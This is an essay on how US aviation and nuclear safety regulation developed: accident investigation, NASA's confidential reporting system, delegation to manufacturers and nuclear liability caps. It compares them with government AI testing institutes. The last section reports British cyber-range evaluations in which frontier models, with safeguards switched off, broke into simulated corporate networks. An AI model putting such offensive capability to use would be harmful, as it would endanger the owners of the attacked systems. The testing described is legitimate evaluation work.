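The department's staff now had to explain crashes that their own beacons, rules or inspections might have helped cause. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission points out that an honest finding could embarrass the department or an American company. The conflict became public after an airliner crashed in Missouri in May 1935, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators put much of the blame on the airline, TWA, while a Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed the department and its navigation aids.

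Franklin Roosevelt was slow to accept an independent aviation authority. *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, an encyclopedia article, reports that as late as the summer of 1937 he wanted to leave the airlines to the Interstate Commerce Commission, and that officials in several departments were trying to keep their own control over air travel. Hearings changed his mind, and he signed the Act on 23 June 1938. It created a Civil Aeronautics Authority and a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents without pressure from industry or government.

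The Air Safety Board lasted two years. In April 1940 Roosevelt sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. IV* (1940), which abolished it and gave investigations to a new Civil Aeronautics Board that also wrote the safety rules. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans* (1940), he complained of friction within the Air Safety Board and called it "helpless to take positive steps" to stop accidents from recurring. He argued that investigators who could write rules and revoke certificates would act promptly on their findings. His argument was reasonable, but the new board would have to investigate crashes in which its own rules might be at fault.

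Time magazine reported later that year that the airlines had flown a record 15 months without an accident before the change and had suffered four fatal ones since. Some pilots and operators blamed the reorganisation. The numbers are too small to show whether they were right or the accidents were a short run of bad luck.

| From | Who licenses | Who writes safety rules | Who investigates accidents |
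|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce |
| 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Air Safety Board |
| 1940 | Civil Aeronautics Administration | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1958 | Federal Aviation Agency | Federal Aviation Agency | Civil Aeronautics Board |
| 1967 | FAA, within the Department of Transportation | FAA | National Transportation Safety Board, within the same department |
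| 1975 | FAA | FAA | National Transportation Safety Board, independent |

The 1958 change followed a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in June 1956 that killed all 128 people aboard. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes the collision as a catalyst for creating the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called. The new agency took over the safety rules and left investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board. This undid Roosevelt's merger, although the law's main purpose was to put control of the airspace under one agency.

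In 1967 the investigators moved to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), part of the new Department of Transportation. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* reports that the NTSB started with 185 staff, all from the old board's safety bureau. The FAA was in the same department, and the NTSB often ended up investigating it, according to the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board*. Congress therefore passed the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, and the NTSB left the department on 1 April 1975. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all other agencies. Congress also voted in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

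The separation took 49 years and went backwards once, so the 1926 arrangement was hard to change but not permanent. A working staff of investigators carried over from one body to the next. The NTSB still cannot order anyone to act. It reports that recipients carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed, not counting those still open. The NTSB can expect more from the FAA than an institute that only runs tests could expect from an unregulated firm, because the FAA can turn a recommendation into a condition of a licence.

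The FAA's own double role, as both regulator and promoter of aviation, lasted longer, until Congress ended it in 1996. After a DC-10 crashed at Chicago in May 1979, members of Congress asked whether one agency should do both jobs. The FAA's *Bond Defends Dual Role* (1979) records its administrator, Langhorne Bond, denying that they conflicted.

### A warning that reached one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in a storm. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet, an altitude that applied only to a later part of the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

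Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place at night, and had discovered it only after landing. NASA's paper *ASRS* recounts that the pilots reported the mistake to United's new internal reporting programme, which sent a warning to every United pilot. There was no way to share such a warning with other airlines.

A later account puts more of the blame on the government. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Linda Connell, a former head of NASA's reporting system, said United had told the FAA that its crews found the clearance language confusing, but the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, the country lacked a way to act on reports as well as a way to collect them.

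### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

The FAA started its own reporting scheme in the spring of 1975. In its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency said that if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, it would discipline nobody involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also admitted that people's willingness to report depended heavily on anonymity. Yet the form went to an FAA office in Washington with the reporter's name and signature on it, next to a box for requesting anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

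Pilots had reason to be wary. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near collisions, which began in 1968 with a promise of immunity. The agency withdrew the promise after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the study. Participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. When the agency made a new promise in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. According to Connell, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

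So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots and already employed researchers on human error. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) set out the new procedure. The reporter's name went on a strip at the top of the form, which NASA tore off, stamped and posted back as a receipt, normally within a day or two unless an analyst needed to phone with questions. If the FAA asked about an incident within 45 days, NASA would confirm whether a timely report existed but not who had sent it. Only reports of accidents or crimes went to the authorities with names attached.

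The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its early work, counts 1,464 reports in the first quarter, which led to 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year. Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's scheme at roughly tenfold, while AOPA's article states that the FAA's scheme had received no reports in its first six months. These accounts contradict each other, but both indicate a large increase.

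This is unusually good evidence about what made people report, because the FAA offered almost the same waiver of discipline in both years. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA also won over the main aviation organisations before the relaunch, partly by agreeing to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database.

The volume of reports has kept growing. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million, with more than 10,000 usually arriving each month, although only 8,846 came in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports. These numbers do not measure how often things go wrong, since volunteers choose what to report and NASA's analysts may not check their accounts with anyone else.

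### Did reporting work because licences already existed?

Immunity matters only to people who could otherwise be punished. In 1976 the FAA could suspend a pilot's certificate, cutting off the pilot's income at least temporarily. Its offer not to punish pilots was valuable because fifty years of licensing had given it the power to do so. Some airline managers understood this. Bond complained that one carrier had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

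The aviation groups replied that few reports had much to do with punishment. Eisenbraun cites a finding that only about 3 per cent of some 5,500 reports a year concerned enforcement. That figure seems to rest on 175 reports that matched an FAA enquiry in a sample from 1978, so it leaves out every pilot who filed in case the FAA found out. Connell's figure, that about 42 per cent of reports involve no infraction, is more informative. It means that a large share of reporters had no penalty to escape, but more than half may have had one.

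The events of 1979 offer a rough test of whether reporting depended on a broad waiver. Bond wanted to abolish the waiver, which he said had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in two years. After protests and a congressional hearing, he settled for narrowing it. From July 1979 it protected only the person who filed the report, and only if the violation was inadvertent and the person had no earlier one on record. Even then, the FAA could record the violation, though not impose a penalty. In return, a regulation now barred the agency from using the reports as evidence, except for information about crimes and accidents. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Some of that growth came from heavier air traffic and wider knowledge of the scheme, but a broad waiver was clearly not essential.

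Reynard, who had run the system for years, drew a similar distinction in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA had offered the waiver in 1975 and 1976 without a specific request from the aviation community. Reynard thought such a scheme could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases. Both protections assume that an authority can punish. Confidentiality also shields a reporter from an employer or an angry colleague.

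Because the FAA could suspend licences, it could offer leniency in exchange for incident reports, but this same power made it the wrong body to collect them. Having NASA collect the reports solved that problem and left the FAA able to offer leniency. It is doubtful that the agencies could have made this bargain before licensing existed. This matters for AI incident databases because most AI developers hold no licence that a regulator could threaten to suspend.

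Licensing also meant that there was a regulator who could act on the reports. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller cleared the pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, then directed the plane over high ground. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA, which had already received a similar report, alerted the FAA, and the FAA changed the procedure. Seeing results like this gives pilots a reason to report other than immunity.

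The argument that licences must come first is weaker outside aviation. NASA lists firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have built their own reporting systems after seeing aviation's, and many workers in those fields hold no equivalent of a pilot's certificate. Such systems can evidently start without federal licences, though NASA gives no figures on how well they work. Britain took another route in 1976 by making reports compulsory, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. A compulsory system depends even more than a voluntary one on an authority that can penalise people who fail to report.

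### Manufacturers as inspectors

A common explanation traces the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to the government having too few inspectors to check a fast-growing industry. On this account, it borrowed the manufacturers' engineers and could never afterwards do without them. This would be a clear case of an early lack of capacity shaping a licensing system for generations.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had done much of the certification work. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the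 FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not.

Federal licensing has relied on manufacturers from the start. The 1926 Act let the Secretary of Commerce accept reports on an aircraft from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers or owners", and it let private examiners do the periodic checks. Congress wrote these clauses before the department had any aircraft inspectors, so it cannot have been responding to an overloaded inspectorate. It may have foreseen one, since the department's aviation branch started small. The branch made its first airworthiness inspection in December 1926, had three aircraft for inspection work the following April, and sent pilots to private doctors for medical examinations.

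Scarcity may explain why the Act allowed delegation, but it does not explain why delegation lasted another ninety years. The Act did not require it, and any later Congress could have paid for more inspectors. The early shortage counts as a cause only if relying on manufacturers became harder to stop over time. This could have happened because engineers learn things from running tests that they cannot learn from reading the results, and the gap in knowledge widens with every new design. But the same gap would open wherever aircraft are complicated and manufacturers pay better than governments. The European Union's aviation safety agency, set up only in 2002, also relies heavily on manufacturers' design organisations. Europe reached this similar arrangement without America's 1926 law, which suggests that the nature of the work matters more than the early shortage did.

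The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a company to act for the government, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under a rule it adopted in 2005, it could authorise the company as a whole, and the company's managers then chose and supervised the people who did this work. Boeing was working under this system when it developed the 737 MAX. It also sought approval for the aircraft as an amendment to the original 737's certificate, which dated from 1967, so some newer requirements did not apply in full.

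Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and it must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features. Manufacturers' employees still do much of the certification work.

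## What followed from promoting nuclear power and capping liability first?

Like aviation, nuclear power began with one body that both promoted and regulated it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private reactors in the United States for the first time. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, responsible both for encouraging companies to build reactors and for protecting the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the rush to develop nuclear power to the Cold War. The country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union would have it first.

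The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company could get a construction permit by giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and it had to settle the remaining safety questions before it loaded fuel. This let construction start early, but refusing to license a plant was bound to be harder once its owner had paid for it.

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Before the commission decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission granted a conditional permit by a vote of three to one and refused to show Michigan's governor the panel's report.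 In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

After the permit dispute, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, asked the committee's staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. The shortage of engineers helped keep the two roles together for another 17 years.

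### A limit on liability before anyone could estimate the risk

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get. Manufacturers and utilities still thought this was too little. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that without government coverage the company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability for any one accident at the combined $560 million.

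According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because it had no reliable way to estimate the damage. The best attempt was WASH-740, which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the AEC in March 1957. Its upper estimates were that an accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the new limit. Experts could only guess how likely this was, and their guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

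The same Act made licensing stricter. Anderson attached amendments that gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance, and Congress had this leverage only because it had not yet granted the cap.

Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, and the Act now runs until the end of 2065. The limit stayed at $560 million until 1982, by which time inflation had removed about 70 per cent of its value, an example of drift. A 1975 amendment made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, and their contributions gradually replaced the government's. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission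 (NRC), dates the end of federal cover for large reactors to November 1982, when the 80th received its licence. The amounts in force in 2025, listed in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, come to more than $16 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million for each reactor site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
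| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed sum |

Changing the amount of the liability cap has proved easier than removing the cap. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, so ending the Act would leave a gap in ordinary insurance. Arceneaux and colleagues also conclude that letting the Act lapse without a similar replacement would be inconsistent with an international convention on nuclear liability that the United States has joined. At several renewals, suppliers have told Congress, much as General Electric did in 1957, that they would probably leave the industry if their liability were not limited.

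Later figures suggest the limit could still be too low. Arceneaux and colleagues took the worst accidents from plant owners' own risk studies and found estimated off-site costs of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage.

It is less clear that the cap made owners careless. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million. A cleanup bill that large gives an owner a strong reason to avoid such an accident, whatever the liability limit. The cap does more to weaken an owner's incentive to prevent a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where other people bear most of the harm.

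The system also left courts little say over how much care the industry had to take. In 1966 Congress provided for the industry to waive its main legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. When people sued over Three Mile Island, which did not qualify for the waiver, a federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that federal radiation limits set the standard of care. Supporters of liability for AI harm often hope that courts will instead work out a standard themselves.

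### Reactors grew faster than the evidence

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers, and sales rose from four reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were for 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had operated a plant much above 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

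Engineers had relied on the containment, the strong building around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material even if the core melted. But reactors had grown larger, and in 1967 an AEC task force accepted that a large molten core might break through. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if the normal supply escapes. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study this kind of accident, but it diverted money from the project to develop breeder reactors.

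In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let its coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90 per cent of that water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that the cooling systems would fail. Even so, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress while it rushed out interim standards. The standards satisfied few critics, and in early 1972 the AEC opened hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half. Its own experts disagreed in public. The final rule made only small but important changes to the standards.

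This episode is the best evidence that the AEC's double role did harm. Promotion drew money away from the tests and then gave officials a reason to hide the results, because bad news might have slowed orders and threatened support for the breeder reactor. Hiding the results helped the AEC's critics more than the experiments alone could have. Walker and Wellock also stress that the agency often imposed requirements the industry did not want, and that the disputes obscured this.

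Congress voted to split the AEC in 1974. Critics had compared the agency to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the Arab oil embargo of 1973 strongly influenced the timing. President Nixon asked for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster. The reform therefore drew support both from people who wanted stricter regulation and from people who wanted quicker approvals. The NRC opened as the regulator in January 1975, and another agency took over research and development.

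### Calculating the risk afterwards

In 1972 the AEC commissioned Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The final version of his Reactor Safety Study appeared in October 1975, eighteen years after the liability cap. It introduced probabilistic risk assessment to reactor safety. In this method, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace the failures that could follow each one, and multiply the probabilities along each route. For example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, the core would melt by that route once in 100,000 years.

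Multiplying the probabilities of two failures understates the risk if analysts overlook a single cause that can produce both. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation on electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

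Rasmussen's team concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures and other familiar hazards. Reviewers objected that the study left out many ways an accident could happen and that its data did not support the comparisons in its summary. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The study's more useful detailed results indicated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks, but regulators kept concentrating on large breaks.

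On 28 March 1979 a small valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The instruments did not show clearly that the reactor was losing coolant, so the operators sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactive material escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning. In aviation, too, a warning had not been passed on before the TWA crash near Dulles. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to review operating experience, 22 years after Congress had capped liability for nuclear accidents.

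The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Insurance gives owners a financial reason to earn good grades. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own plants. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion per site. The NRC notes that only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this cover. The utilities own that insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

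The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors agreed to this because another bad accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. Rees also shows the limits of peer pressure through the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had more influence after that. It put pressure on the company's board, and the company's top managers left.

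### One design and the rules written for it

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, presents their success as a case of technological lock-in. The US Navy chose light water for submarines and paid for much of its development, so the design had a long lead when utilities began to buy reactors. Each sale then brought more experience and lower costs, and light water was well established before rival designs were ready.

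The fixed-price contracts of the 1960s increased that lead. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors below cost and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. This helped the technology that was already ahead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis saw selling below cost as a way for a better technology to escape lock-in.

In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill by Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore for the government to build six pilot plants, each with a different design. Those plants could have let utilities compare designs before committing to one. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the country lost by adopting light water. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, but those were used far less, so both their faults and their strengths are less well known. Lock-in was also never complete, since Canada developed heavy-water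 reactors and kept using them.

Licensing added to the advantage of light-water reactors. The AEC issued its basic reactor regulations, known as Part 50, in 1956, and at first it judged each design separately. It later wrote detailed rules based on the reactors that companies were building. The emergency cooling rule that came out of the 1972 hearings, for example, was for light-water reactors. Companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions, which made licensing slower but didn't make it impossible. In December 2023 the NRC permitted Kairos Power to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt under Part 50.

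Congress ordered an alternative in 2019, and the resulting rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. They set safety standards for any type of reactor and let developers use risk analysis to decide how to meet them. Regulators could hardly have written such rules in 1956, when they had no common measure of risk for different designs. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by at least half. Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes in place (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026), so it is a case of layering, one that took seventy years.

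Other recent reforms have given the regulator some responsibility for promotion again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that, in the words of Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, directed the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". The NRC (2026) now includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power" in its stated purpose. Unlike the AEC, it does not develop reactors itself.

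The order has already changed how the NRC works. In October 2026 the agency finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors in Energy Department or War Department programmes, though the agency will still judge safety independently (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supports the change (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026), but it narrows a check that Congress strengthened in 1957 after the AEC overrode the committee's doubts about the Detroit reactor.

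### Why did American utilities stop ordering reactors?

Three Mile Island cannot have started the decline in reactor orders. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* dates the collapse to about five years before the accident. Utilities placed a few more orders up to 1978 but later cancelled them. The NRC resumed licensing after a pause and granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors during the 1980s, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

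Slower growth in electricity demand is a better explanation. Electricity use had been growing by around 7 per cent a year, and utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate. Many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered, and high interest rates made it expensive to keep building them. By 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that no electric utility would seriously consider a new reactor.

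Construction costs also rose steeply in the United States. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared reactors in several countries and found that costs rose much more slowly in many of the others and fell in some. France and South Korea built large fleets of light-water reactors, so the choice of design did not make stagnation inevitable. Mixing promotion with regulation did not make it inevitable either, since France's nuclear safety office was part of the industry ministry while the country built most of its reactors.

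The AEC's early choices may still have contributed to the American cost problem. It issued construction permits before companies had finished their designs, and it allowed reactors to grow much larger before anyone had experience running large ones. When new safety requirements arrived, builders had to alter half-finished plants. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence that settles most design questions before construction begins. The first reactors to start up under it, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion.

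## What have AI testing institutes achieved without legal powers?

Governments overseeing frontier AI have more often started by measuring risks, whereas American officials capped liability for nuclear accidents eighteen years before anyone produced a detailed estimate of the risk. Since late 2023, many governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks but usually have no enforcement powers. Supporters hoped that testing would help bring about AI laws, as the work of the Department of Agriculture's chemists had helped bring about food and drug laws.

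### Britain's institute and the missing bill

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for it: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release models. Ministers planned to understand the models first, which would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI".

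Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent body. So a law built around the institute was a real option within a year of its founding.

In February 2025 the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK Government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The shift in focus was a mild case of conversion, since in 2023 the government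 had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's likely early subjects, but now it said the institute would not focus on bias.

The bill did not appear. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the technology department that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research into serious risks and repeated the point about existing regulators. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill.

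### The American institute and the network

The Biden administration announced an American institute in the same week as Britain's and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency that does not regulate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. By the end of the year the American and British institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

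Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The repeal ended that requirement but left the US AI Safety Institute in place. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of arranging voluntary tests with developers, and also became responsible for assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that burdened American companies.

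The institute survived a government that had campaigned against the policy behind it, which is some evidence that it was durable. In this case testing capacity outlasted a legal obligation, but the obligation rested on an executive order, which is much easier to repeal than a statute. No statute establishes the centre either, though bills in Congress would do so.

In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI testing institutes. The network cannot bind its members, but they have run joint tests on the same models, partly because small differences in method can change a model's score. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Canada's institute has taken a similar name. Both dropped the word "safety" from their names but have continued testing.

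### Twenty jurisdictions on one date

The broadest survey of what governments have built is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It covers the EU and nineteen countries, ranging from Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru, but leaves out the United States and China because it includes only places that host no frontier developer. Five researchers, with some help from AI models, read laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded, for each provision, who had to do what and with what legal force. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and recorded the absence of a rule as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

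The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 22 per cent were in binding law. Evaluation was one of the weakest areas. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding. Four of those required someone to carry out an evaluation, and two applied to the company that built the model. Those two were in the EU and South Korea, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a testing institute or an equivalent, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found.

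Schwab and colleagues describe Britain, Japan, Canada and several others as building "capacity first, obligation deferred". This fairly describes the documents, but the survey can't show whether the order mattered. It records what existed on 30 July 2026, so it can't distinguish a country with a testing institute whose law was a year away from one that would never pass a law. Adding the institutes' founding dates would not be enough to show whether the order mattered either. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, and its legislature passed the country's AI law a month later, too soon for the institute's work to have shaped it.

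The data are weak evidence against the idea that having an institute makes a government less likely to legislate. The EU and South Korea both have an evaluation body and legally require developers to evaluate their models, while none of the nine jurisdictions without such a body has that requirement. But two cases out of eleven could easily be chance, and governments with more money and staff may find it easier to create both an institute and a law.

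The sample also suggests a different reason for the lack of powers. A government that hosts no frontier developer has to regulate companies based abroad, which could refuse to offer their models there. It may choose to test models because it doubts it can compel those companies to comply. An expert the researchers interviewed attributed Canada's reluctance to pass a general AI law to a priority on commercial growth. In either case, the lack of law has a cause separate from when the institute was founded, so founding it earlier or later might have changed little.

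Legal powers also don't fully determine what companies do. A Japanese interviewee said that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". An institute without legal powers may have more influence in a country like Japan than in Britain.

### What the testers produced

The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, which few governments had managed in this field. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, and Inspect runs a model through them, provides tools such as a web browser when needed, and scores the results. Other institutes and some developers now use it. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but it may also lead later testers to keep to methods it handles well.

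Access to unreleased models took longer. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release. By late 2026 OpenAI was giving it a pre-release model with the safeguards against hacking switched off, so that testers could see what it could do.

The institute has used this access to test models on the cyber ranges it builds, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range,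 Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models were tested with their safeguards off, so the results do not describe the versions the public gets. The range also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended.

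The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute published its results on 1 December. No British law would have let the institute delay the launch. Britain also has no regulator that could act on the institute's findings, as the FAA can act on the NTSB's.

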